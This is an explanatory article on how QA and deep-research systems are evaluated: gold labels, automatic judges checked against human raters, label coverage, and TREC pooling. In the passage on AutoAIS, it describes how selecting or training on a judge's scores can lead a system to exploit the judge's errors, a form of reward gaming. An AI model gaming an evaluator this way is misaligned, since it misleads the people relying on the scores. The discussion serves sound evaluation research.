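The test is also expensive to run, because a system may need dozens of searches to find one answer, even though checking the answer takes a moment. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses a subset of 120 questions because the full set costs too much for many academic laboratories. Half are for developing systems and half for testing them. With only 60 test questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

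### Gold labels for the evidence

BrowseComp's labels contain only answers, so they can't show whether a system found good evidence or guessed. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected the evidence too in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and had it search the web for pages that supported each clue in the question. Annotators then read the pages, marked the passages that supported the clues, and decided whether a person could answer the whole question from them. If not, the annotators had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

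Annotators also recorded which pages contained the answer itself, even if not word for word. For example, if a question asks how many publications a researcher has, a page listing the researcher's seven papers contains the answer even if the number 7 doesn't appear on it. A program that searched for the answer string would miss this page.

Chen and colleagues kept 830 of the 1,266 questions. The o3 model provided no usable evidence for 124, they couldn't download all the pages for another 137, and 175 failed the human check. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours on the labelling, or about 24 minutes for each question they examined. When annotators checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average. Each question now has about six supporting documents, compared with fewer than two passages in KILT. Together with pages that could mislead a search, these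 make up a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so every system searches the same material.

With these labels, researchers can separate finding evidence from reading it. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with a simple keyword search and 35.4% with a stronger search model. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% correctly. Annotators checked the remaining questions and confirmed that the documents were sufficient for those too. Researchers can also use the labels to score citations. With the stronger search model, on average 83% of the documents GPT-5 cited were labelled as evidence, and it cited 62% of the labelled documents.

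This is close to the collection of gold pairs that Bohnet and colleagues had doubts about, and it works well as long as the collection of documents stays fixed. Any document without a label is scored as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding about 9.7 million web pages. The share of labelled evidence that the stronger search model found in its top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new pages may have been good evidence that nobody had labelled. But the accuracy of a model that used this search tool also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so at least some of the new pages must have been distractions.

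Later teams have found more evidence for the same questions. *RIVO* (2026) added 30,206 documents to the collection, including supporting documents that four PhD students had verified. *CORE* (2026) uses a version that applies the questions to an independent collection of 553 million documents. Its builders kept a question only if automatic checks, a separate agent and human reviewers all found support there for every step. Evaluators can therefore move gold pairs to a new collection, but they have to check the pairs again each time.

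### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can test the answer itself, so nobody needs a label or a rater. If a model writes a function that sorts lists, a test program can run it on a thousand lists and check that each comes back in order, however the model wrote the code. A proof checker such as Lean accepts any valid proof of a formally stated theorem, even one no mathematician has thought of. The evaluator specifies what a correct answer has to do instead of listing correct answers, so coverage isn't a problem. In OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could write working attacks on software, for instance, the model found and used two previously unknown security flaws, which couldn't have been on any list. Evaluators can still write a bad specification. A function may pass every test and fail on an input that nobody tried, and a theorem's formal statement may differ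 from what its author meant.

### What these questions leave out

Much of what people ask doesn't fit any of these designs. SimpleQA's rules exclude questions about which of two options is better, what someone should do, or anything that may change next month. Its trainers wrote the questions for the test, and a third of the answers are dates. Tests built from real queries are selective too. Srivastava and Memon note that the version of Natural Questions most researchers use keeps only questions with answers of up to five tokens (words or parts of words). Of the 52 datasets they reviewed, they found only one, ELI5, for questions that need a long answer.

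The part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) that tests models' memory is closer to ordinary use because its questions reflect what many users want to know. But it includes only facts that never change or that the question ties to a date, and Wikipedia must support every answer. It also excludes questions that were easy for models.

This selection would matter less if systems that did well on such questions also did well on open-ended ones. Wei and colleagues say it is unresolved whether models that give correct short answers also write accurate long ones. OpenAI's published results allow a rough comparison between scores on BrowseComp and scores on HealthBench Professional, in which a model grades free-form replies to medical questions.

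| Model | BrowseComp | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 60.9% |

The two tests rank three of the six pairs of models in the same order and the other three in the opposite order, so Kendall's tau is 0. This is weak evidence, since all four models are strong, several of the gaps are small and the tests cover different subjects. Adding much weaker models would probably raise the correlation, because they would do badly on both tests.

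Goloburda and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison, though it concerns methods for detecting wrong answers, not the quality of the answers themselves. They tested 16 ways of estimating how likely a model's answer is to be right, such as asking the model how confident it is or checking whether it gives the same answer repeatedly. They used 539 questions with one correct answer and 539 versions that accept any of several. A method scores 1 if it ranks answers as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. Averaged over five models, all 16 methods did worse when several answers were acceptable. The method that came first on single-answer questions fell from 0.64 to 0.39 and ranked eleventh. Asking the model for its confidence, which had come second, fell from 0.61 to 0.26 and ranked last.

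## The case for automatic judges checked against people

Supporters of automatic judges agree that people should set the standard, but don't think people need to rate every answer. If a model's scores match human ratings closely enough on a sample, researchers can use the model to score answers that people don't have time to rate.

Automatic judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than experts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank research reports written by different AI systems. The experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and earned $31 an hour on average. Two experts ranked each of 200 sets of three, which adds up to more than 300 hours of work and nearly $10,000. The researchers later tried several other language models as judges, and could check all of them against the existing rankings.

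Bohnet and colleagues also scored four of the 20 systems in their two tables of design variants only automatically, and had people rate the other 16.

Supporters don't expect an automatic judge to match people perfectly, since people don't always agree with each other. For *QuArch* (2025), a test of reasoning about computer architecture, up to three experts graded each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the experts' majority verdict 89.4% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed among themselves. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, makes this comparison with people a formal rule. It uses the task creator's grade as the reference and measures how far the judge's grades and each independent reviewer's grades are from it. The judge passes if its grades are at least as close to the reference as those of half the reviewers.

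### Scoring support with an entailment model

AutoAIS is a model trained to recognise entailment. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely it is that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Bohnet and colleagues used a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on several collections of text pairs with labels for entailment and similar relations. The scoring has four steps:

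1. The passage that the system cited becomes the premise.
2. The question and the system's answer together become the hypothesis.
3. The model computes the probability of the label that means "entailed".
4. The answer scores 1 if this probability is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The system's overall score is the average over all the test questions.

One of the questions was "who does marge's voice on the simpsons". A system answered "Julie Kavner" and cited a paragraph about the producers asking Kavner to voice Marge. The answer would score 1 whether the model gave entailment a probability of 0.93 or 0.51, so a borderline case counts as much as a clear one. The model doesn't need a gold answer, and it doesn't check whether the paragraph is true.

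### Scoring with a prompted language model

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives its task in a prompt. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, describe it as a function

*J*(*I*, *C*) = (*e*, *z*).

The instruction *I* contains the original question and the kind of verdict required. It may also include a reference answer or a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). The content *C* is one answer to score, two to compare or several to rank. The model returns a verdict *z*, usually with an explanation *e*, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's output.

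Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used a judge that compares an answer with a gold answer. It runs two prompts that present the two answers in different orders, because the order can affect the verdict. Each prompt returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for a full match. A program divides both numbers by 4 and averages them:

score = ½ (*S*₁/4 + *S*₂/4).

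The gold answer to the question about Marge is "Julie Deborah Kavner". Exact match gives "Julie Kavner" a 0 because the middle name is missing. If one of the judge's two prompts returned 4 for "Julie Kavner" and the other returned 2, the judge's score would be 0.75.

Evaluators can give an LLM judge a new task by rewriting its prompt, while AutoAIS can only check whether a source supports an answer. At TREC, for instance, LLM judges check long answers against lists of required facts. But this flexibility makes the scores sensitive to the prompt's wording, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection into the final estimate.

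### How AutoAIS and exact match compare with human ratings

Across whole systems, AutoAIS had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with Bohnet and colleagues' human ratings, compared with 0.45 for exact match. One very weak system, which raters scored at 26%, strongly affects the exact-match result. For the other 15 rated systems in the two tables, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.98 for AutoAIS and 0.25 for exact match.

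Three of the systems show how exact match can go wrong. All three search Wikipedia with the same search model, then write an answer from what they find. They differ in how many passages they read and in which one they return as evidence.

| System | Passages read | Passage returned | Exact match | AutoAIS | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTR-10 | Top one | The same one | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
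| RTR-11 | Top 50 | Top one | 53.3 | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| RTR-12 | Top 50 | The highest-ranked one containing the answer | 53.3 | 64.1 | 63.3 |

RTR-11 scores 12.2 points higher than RTR-10 on exact match but 14.5 points lower with human raters. Reading 50 passages probably helps RTR-11 find the expected answer, but the system always cites the top passage, even if the answer came from another one. RTR-12 instead cites a passage that contains the answer. It scores 12.3 points higher than RTR-11 with human raters but the same on exact match, which doesn't depend on the cited passage.

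The correlation of 0.45 is low partly because the two scores measure different things. Exact match tests whether the answer is the expected one, while the raters judged whether the passage supported it. Comparing exact match with human ratings of whether the answers were true would be fairer to it and might give a higher correlation.

The labels were also part of the problem. Bohnet and colleagues read through the disagreements and found answers worded differently from the label (such as "Julie Kavner"), outdated labels (such as the one for Clemson's last championship), and questions with several valid answers (such as the one about the Boston tea).

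AutoAIS ranks the systems well but measures the differences between them less reliably. Its score for RTR-10 was 0.8 points higher than the raters' score, while its score for a system that needed very little training data was 6.7 points lower. A developer comparing these two systems with AutoAIS would pick the right one but overestimate its lead, which is 24.4 points on AutoAIS and 16.9 in the human ratings.

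### Why the same judge does worse on single answers

Within a single system, AutoAIS agreed only moderately with the raters question by question, so Bohnet and colleagues advise against relying much on its score for any one question.

Bohnet and colleagues also built versions of two systems that used individual AutoAIS scores to choose their evidence. Each version scored the 50 passages it had retrieved and returned the one with the highest score. The human rating rose from 65.5% to 71.4% for one system and from 55.6% to 59.0% for the other, so AutoAIS helped find better evidence. But both ratings were lower than the AutoAIS scores would have predicted, which made these versions outliers in the otherwise strong correlation between AutoAIS scores and human ratings.

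Picking the highest of 50 scores favours passages that AutoAIS overrates. Suppose none of the 50 passages supports an answer, and AutoAIS wrongly accepts 2% of such passages. A system that submits one passage without consulting AutoAIS has a 2% chance of getting undeserved credit. If the errors are independent, a system that searches all 50 for a high score has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one passage that AutoAIS wrongly accepts.

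Bohnet and colleagues therefore left out the AutoAIS scores of these versions and asked others to keep the two uses separate. Training a system on a judge's scores, which Bohnet and colleagues suggest as a future use of AutoAIS, could cause the same problem. The system could learn to produce answers the judge overrates, and a correlation measured before training wouldn't reveal this.

### Judging with a gold answer or a source

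An LLM judge's task is easier when the prompt includes a gold answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two texts agree. Goloburda and colleagues had a person check 50 answers from each model for each type of question. The judge agreed with this person on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer, and on 99.3% of answers to questions where any of several answers was acceptable.

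Agreement is lower when answers are longer or more technical. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested GPT-4o on legal questions that came with official answers. The LLM judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of the responses. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected a response that people had accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that people had rejected. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.0% according to the raters and 62.1% according to the judge. Many of the responses that only the judge rejected were presumably like the example in the paper, which was consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

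A judge can also compare an answer with the source it came from. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) did this for a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 received the text the chatbot had retrieved and scored each answer from 0 to 2 for support and for correctness. Its kappa with the human raters was 0.40 for support but only 0.14 for correctness. On average, it scored correctness 0.2 points higher than people did. Support is probably easier to judge because all the evidence is in the prompt, while a correct answer may depend on something the chatbot failed to retrieve.

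### Judging without either

A judge with neither a gold answer nor a source has to rely on what it learned in training. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on questions the judge can't answer itself.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. One question asks what Abigail's accounts for 2023 should show if she leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 in March of each of the next two years. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. She has paid $3,000 of this, and the accounts must show the other $4,875 as still owed. An answer that recorded only the $3,000 payment as the expense could sound just as professional, and a judge without the reference would have to do the calculation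 to notice the mistake.

Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 references and corrected those 15. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The graders had the reference answer and marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

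Five of the six models also served as judges. Each wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five runs. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. When GPT-4o used its own answers as the reference, its kappa with the experts fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer. A judge that repeats the mistake in its own reference answer will accept a wrong response that matches it and reject a correct one.

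Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts.

| Reference in the prompt | κ |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, after people had confirmed it was correct | 0.61 |
| Written for a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

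An irrelevant reference did no harm, but a wrong one was much worse than none. GPT-4o's confirmed answers worked almost as well as those written by people, which suggests that experts could save money by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. They would have to check carefully, given how many of the MT-Bench references were faulty.

The quality of the reference can matter more than the size of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could give better verdicts with a human reference than GPT-4o did without one. With human references, even the weakest LLM judge did better than every older automatic method that Krumdick and colleagues tried, including measures of word overlap. Without references, some judges did no better than those methods.

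The study may overstate how much a reference helps, because the human graders used the same references as the judges. If a reference was wrong or too narrow, it could have misled both, and their shared mistake would have counted as agreement. The models also date from 2024, and today's best models could probably answer many more of these questions. But evaluators often want to test new models on questions that existing models can't answer, and a judge without a reference is least reliable on those questions.

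For difficult questions, the most reliable judges in the study needed a gold answer for each question, so someone still had to write or check one. This weakens the claim that automatic judges can replace gold labels. The judge mainly removes the need for the response to match the gold answer's wording.

### How judges have done in wider tests

Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges of short factual answers and included a gold answer in every prompt. Three trained annotators had scored the same 1,994 answers from six datasets as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.80.

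Judges first had to reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 did. But in an example that Han and colleagues give, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45. They therefore added a second test, which compares the judge's average kappa with the annotators, κ_J, with the kappas among the annotators themselves:

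*z* = (κ_J − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas for the three possible pairs of annotators. A judge passes if *z* is above −1, meaning that it agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other, or better. Of the 54 models, 27 passed both tests.

The exact number of models that pass depends on the cut-off, and σ comes from only three values. If Han and colleagues had allowed *z* to go as low as −1.96, a common threshold in statistics, 33 models would have passed. The result still supports the case for automatic judges, because many are adequate for this kind of task.

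The most capable models weren't the best judges. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, had the highest correlation, 0.88, while the chat version of GPT-5 came 33rd with 0.81. Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a good home computer, just reached 0.80. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a judge with a good reference answer doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

Results vary more in medicine, where judges often have to score qualities such as empathy or safety. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges. Across the 13 studies whose correlations they compared, the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. These figures are lower than Bohnet and colleagues' 0.96, but most of them are probably based on scores for individual outputs, not averages for whole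 systems.

Automatic judges tended to do better when the criteria were specific. When GPT-4 scored clinical skills on a structured examination, its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of experts. The correlation was only 0.48 when GPT-4o scored counselling replies on five aspects of safety, which were more subjective. In another study, a judge checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries for factual accuracy and agreed with experts on 89% of them.

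The review also shows that a validation result can depend heavily on how agreement is defined and which outputs are judged. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, and 0.24 after the researchers had altered the concepts. A judge that passes on one set of outputs may therefore fail on another, even when the task seems the same. Bavaresco (2025) concludes that researchers should carefully validate language models against human judgements before using them as evaluators.

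### Judging long reports

Most tests of LLM judges use answers of a few hundred words or less. Chen, Dong and colleagues built a benchmark of much longer outputs, such as research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing, averaging about 9,250 tokens. For most of the tasks, they measured how often a judge's preference between two outputs matched human experts' preference. They tested eight judges, each with and without references and rubrics.

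The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, was right 67.4% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two outputs. References helped most on the one dataset where judges only had to decide whether a final answer was correct, raising average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. Rubrics raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports but lowered it on some other tasks.

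Judges' accuracy fell with length on some datasets but not on others, and some judges did better on longer pieces of creative writing. Length was also not the only difficulty. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered the general use of simulation software, and only a few sentences dealt with the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human rater gave it 5.87. A judge can apparently give a long, well-organised report a high score even if it barely answers the question.

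Some judges were also inconsistent. When Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini reversed its preference for 78.7% of pairs, and Kimi K2.6 for 10.6%. An evaluator can detect this without human ratings by running each comparison in both orders.

A low match with human preferences doesn't always mean the judge is bad. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the automatic score agreed with an expert's preference between two reports 51.6% of the time, but two experts agreed with each other only 55.0% of the time. In both figures, a tie called by only one side counts as a disagreement. Several of the six systems were also close in quality, which made the choice harder. By the standard that supporters propose, the judge did almost as well as a person. But this result gives little reason to trust its verdict on any one report, since even the experts often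 disagreed.

As in Bohnet and colleagues' study, the automatic scores were better at ranking systems than individual reports. Kendall's tau was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for reports. The figure for systems rose to 0.70 without Elicit, a research tool whose reports the experts consistently ranked lower than the judge did. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into the same format, and suspect that this made Elicit's look worse to the experts. With so few systems, one unusual system can change tau a lot.

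A newer study, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found much closer agreement between GPT-5.5 and people on 80 pairs of research reports. GPT-5.5 scored each report against a list of criteria, compared the two reports in both orders and looked up some of the important claims. Its verdict matched the human preference for 69 of the 80 pairs, or 86%. It matched 67 when it simply read both reports and chose one, so the extra steps may have made no real difference.

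Wu and colleagues' method chose the same report as people in 69 of the 73 pairs where people preferred one. People called another seven pairs a tie, but the method picked a winner in each. On which report had better evidence, it matched people on only 59% of the pairs. A developer could use this method to find out which of two reports readers would prefer, but would still need people to check the evidence.

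## Whether gold labels can cover the correct answers

One question in Natural Questions is "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", and the label is "Peking". A correct answer can fail to match the labels in three ways. A system can write "It used to be called Peking", which contains the right name but isn't the same string. It can answer "Jicheng", an older name that isn't among the labels. If the labels also include evidence, it can answer "Peking" but cite a good passage that isn't labeled. A looser comparison solves the first problem, but the other two require more labels.

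### How coverage affects a ranking

Suppose that the labels never match a wrong answer. A system's score is then

score = accuracy × coverage,

where accuracy is the share of questions it really answers correctly, and coverage is the share of those correct answers that match a label.

| System | Accuracy | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 63% |

System A's true accuracy is 10 points higher than System B's, but its gold-label score is 15 points lower. If the labels covered 75% of both systems' correct answers, A would score 60% and B 52.5%, which are both too low but in the right order. Equal coverage lowers every score by the same factor and so preserves the ranking, but unequal coverage can reverse it.

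The order reverses when the less accurate system has the higher coverage and the ratio of the coverages is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. In the table, these ratios are 90/60 = 1.5 and 80/70 = 1.14. If two systems are close in accuracy, a small difference in coverage can reverse their order. This happens with accuracies of 80% and 78% if the labels cover 75% of the first system's correct answers and 77% of the second's.

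Labels can also match wrong answers. A program that looks for "Peking" anywhere in a reply would accept "Beijing has never been called Peking". If the program accepts a share *f* of the wrong answers, the score rises by (1 − accuracy) × *f*, and systems that write long replies may benefit most.

### The same answer in other words

Unequal coverage distorted the rankings of real systems when language models began to compete with older question-answering systems. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions. Ten searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, which answered from memory. One saw only the question, while the other also saw 64 example questions with answers.

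Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers. They could use a search engine, but they didn't know which system had written an answer or whether it was a gold answer. They disagreed on 202 answers, mostly because the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person helped settle the disagreements. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the gold labels and scored the systems again. Dividing the old score by the new one gives the coverage of the original labels.

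| System | Exact match | Human rating | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 45% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 69% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 73% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 78% |

For the ten systems that searched Wikipedia, coverage was between 69% and 78%. EMDR², which came first on exact match, fell behind the InstructGPT version with examples in the human ratings. Kendall's tau between exact match and the human ratings was 0.23 for all twelve systems, but the published scores give 0.64 for the ten that searched. Exact match compared systems passably when they answered in the same style, but it failed once the comparison included a model that wrote whole sentences.

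About half of the correct answers that exact match rejected expressed the label in other words. For example, one label was "1995" and the answer was "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995."

Evaluators can avoid many of these failures by looking for the gold answer inside the reply. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did this for four language models and used exact match for FiD, an older system that gives short answers. They also judged all the answers themselves and published the verdicts as a dataset called EVOUNA. The version of InstructGPT that Kamalloo and colleagues had used, here called GPT-3.5, scored 50.7% on 3,020 Natural Questions items when a reply only had to contain the gold answer, compared with 14.6% under exact match on the full set of 3,610.

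| System | Natural Questions: string match | Natural Questions: human | TriviaQA: string match | TriviaQA: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 89.6% |

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, every system's string-matching score was 90% or 91% of its human score, and string matching ranked the five systems in the same order as human evaluation. On Natural Questions, string-matching scores ranged from 77% to 86% of the human scores, and FiD swapped ranks with the older version of ChatGPT. FiD probably did relatively well on string matching because it had learned to write answers in the style of the labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that string matching isn't suitable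 for evaluating these systems, but their results are less negative than that, since it agreed with human evaluation on the order of 19 of the 20 pairs of systems across the two datasets.

Label writers can also use patterns that accept several spellings of an answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven of their systems on 444 questions from TREC's 2002 evaluation, which came with such patterns. Pattern-based scores were still 9.9 points too low on average, but they ranked the systems in the same order as the human ratings did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The best system from 2002 had scored 88.1%, and InstructGPT beat it only in the human ratings.

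A language model that compares the reply with the gold answer can handle more variation than a pattern. In the study of 301 questions, exact match rejected 493 correct answers. InstructGPT, acting as a judge, rejected 149 of them, and GPT-4 rejected 137. Judges have improved since, and Goloburda and colleagues found at least 98% agreement between judges and a person.

In 2023, however, model judges also accepted too many wrong answers, especially long ones with invented details. When InstructGPT answered without examples in its prompt, the InstructGPT judge accepted 30 answers that people had rejected, and the GPT-4 judge accepted nine. As a result, the InstructGPT judge scored this version nine points above the one with examples, while people scored it four points below. A judge that accepts correct answers missing from the gold labels can therefore still reverse a ranking if it also accepts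 too many wrong answers written in one style.

### A different answer that is also correct

Some questions have more correct answers than anyone would write down. One asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the label writers hadn't listed the Postal Service. List questions like this accounted for about a fifth of the correct answers that exact match rejected in Kamalloo and colleagues' study. The LLM judges did much worse on these than on answers that differed from the gold label in wording. Comparing "the United States Postal Service" with a gold answer that names some other monopoly doesn't help a judge decide whether the new answer is right.

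Other answers are correct but more general or more specific than the label. For example, Natural Questions has "Oak Island" as the only gold answer to a question about where *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed. "Nova Scotia, Canada" is also correct, though less exact. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, had GPT-3.5 turn each answer into a statement such as "The TV show *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed in Nova Scotia, Canada". An answer passed if the model judged that its statement followed from the corresponding statement for the gold answer, or the other way round.

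On EVOUNA's Natural Questions items, this method agreed with the human verdict on 88% to 93% of answers, depending on the system. String matching agreed on 80% to 90%, and a second person on about 96%. But the method can be too lenient, because vaguer answers such as "in Canada" and "somewhere in North America" also follow from the label "on Oak Island". Yao and Barbosa suggest giving such answers partial marks based on how many reasoning steps separate them from the label.

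Entailment can't help when neither of two correct answers entails the other, as with "Beijing was once called Jicheng" and "Beijing was once called Peking". A judge may still accept "Jicheng" when the label is "Peking" if its training covered the city's history, which is probably true of current models. But it is then relying on its training instead of the label, and Krumdick and colleagues found this unreliable for questions that the judge can't answer itself.

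Even people can't always decide which answers belong on the list of gold labels, because some questions are ambiguous. Asked "who won the oscar for best actor in 1975?", InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson. Kamalloo and colleagues count this as wrong because Nicholson won in 1976. But the 1976 ceremony honoured films from 1975, so someone who took 1975 to be the year of the film would accept the answer. OpenAI's trainers excluded such questions when they wrote SimpleQA, but people who use a search engine don't follow such rules.

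### Pooling: judging only what systems return

Labels for evidence are harder to complete than labels for answers, because a large collection may contain dozens of passages that support the same answer, and nobody can read the whole collection for every question. TREC's organisers have long dealt with this by pooling. They take the first *n* documents that each participating system returns for a question, remove the duplicates, and have assessors judge only these. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

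Pooling can work very well for ordinary document search. Lin (2005) reports in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* that earlier research had found that pools of the first 100 documents from each system ranked systems fairly, even those that hadn't contributed to the pools. If many good systems search in different ways, together they find most of the relevant documents. Problems began to appear when the pool took fewer than 50 documents from each system.

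In TREC's question-answering evaluation, each system could return only one answer and one supporting document per question, so *n* was one. The assessors found an average of about four relevant documents per question, and Lin easily found others that the assessors had never seen. The systems also weren't very diverse. In 2002, 7 of the 34 participants searched only the documents that NIST's own search engine had found. The systems weren't very good either. In 2004, the median score was zero on 92.2% of the factual questions.

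Assessors gave each response one of four labels: correct, inexact (the string included too much or too little), unsupported (the answer was right but the document didn't establish it), or wrong. Afterwards, NIST published patterns for the correct answers and a list of the documents that contained them. NIST intended them to help developers improve their systems, but researchers also used them to score new systems.

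They usually reported two scores. The strict score counts an answer as correct only if it matches a pattern and its document is on the list of supporting documents. This score tends to be too low because the list is incomplete. The lenient score ignores the document and tends to be too high. For example, Jack Johnson is the right answer to a question about the first black heavyweight champion. One document mentions Johnson in a sentence about Joe Louis, a later champion, but doesn't establish that Johnson was the first. An assessor would mark an answer citing this document as unsupported, but the lenient score counts it as correct.

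This can make a large difference for systems that find their answers on the web and then look for a matching document in TREC's collection. One such system couldn't find support for about a quarter of its correct answers, so a lenient score could exceed the true one by as much as a third. Researchers had assumed that the two scores together gave a good idea of how well a system really did, but nobody had tested this before Lin.

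### What happened to systems outside the pool

Lin began with a run in which a person searched the collection and found an answer and a supporting document for each of the first 100 questions from 2002. Apart from a few differences of opinion, this run should have scored 1.0, but its strict score was 0.53 because the patterns and the list missed nearly half of its correct pairs.

Lin then tested how real systems would have scored if they hadn't taken part. For each run, Lin removed the documents that it and other runs from the same organisation had contributed, then scored it again with the remaining labels. Every score fell, and the best systems tended to lose the most. The top run of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446, and from first place to seventh, because the other participants had found too few of the same documents. A new system of the same quality would have looked mediocre next to the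 published results.

Researchers might still use such labels to compare two new systems if both lose about the same amount. Lin tested this on every pair of runs by removing the contributions of both and checking whether the strict scores still ranked them in the same order as the official human scores. The table shows how many pairs changed order. A large difference means the official scores were more than 0.05 apart, the margin that TREC's organisers considered necessary for a reliable comparison.

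| Year | All labels: pairs reversed | Of these, large differences | Both runs' labels removed: pairs reversed | Of these, large differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 192 | 38 | 230 | 48 |
| 2003 | 154 | 13 | 245 | 49 |

The 67 runs from 2002 form 2,211 pairs, so the labels still ordered about 90% of them correctly. Many researchers would accept that for everyday development. But in each year, at least one pair changed order even though the official scores were about 25 points apart. A researcher who has only the labels can't tell which comparisons are wrong, so Lin concluded that nobody should use the labels to decide which technique is better.

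### Looking for the missing passages

Lin considered three ways to make the labels more complete. One was for TREC to ask each system for a long list of documents and judge the first hundred or so, as it planned to do in 2005. This would probably work, but it would add a document-search evaluation to a task that is already hard to evaluate, and assessors would spend most of their time reading irrelevant documents.

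Assessors could also work backwards from a known answer. Vesuvius is the volcano that destroyed Pompeii, so they can search for documents that contain both names. Only 28 of the about one million news articles in TREC's collection contain both, so assessors can easily read them all. One article describes the eruption in 79 AD and clearly supports the answer, while another is about vineyards near the ruins and doesn't support it.

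Searching for the expected words works less well for common facts and for numbers. A search for "Berlin" and "Germany" returns far too many documents to read. For the population of Nigeria, journalists may give a census figure, a projection or a number rounded to the nearest million, so assessors don't know which strings to search for. The method also misses passages that don't contain the expected words. An article dated 20 January 1994 describes Friday as the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death. A reader can work out that Lenin died on 21 January 1924, but a search for "Lenin" and "1924" wouldn't find the article. If the labels leave out such passages, systems that can reason about dates lose credit for using them.

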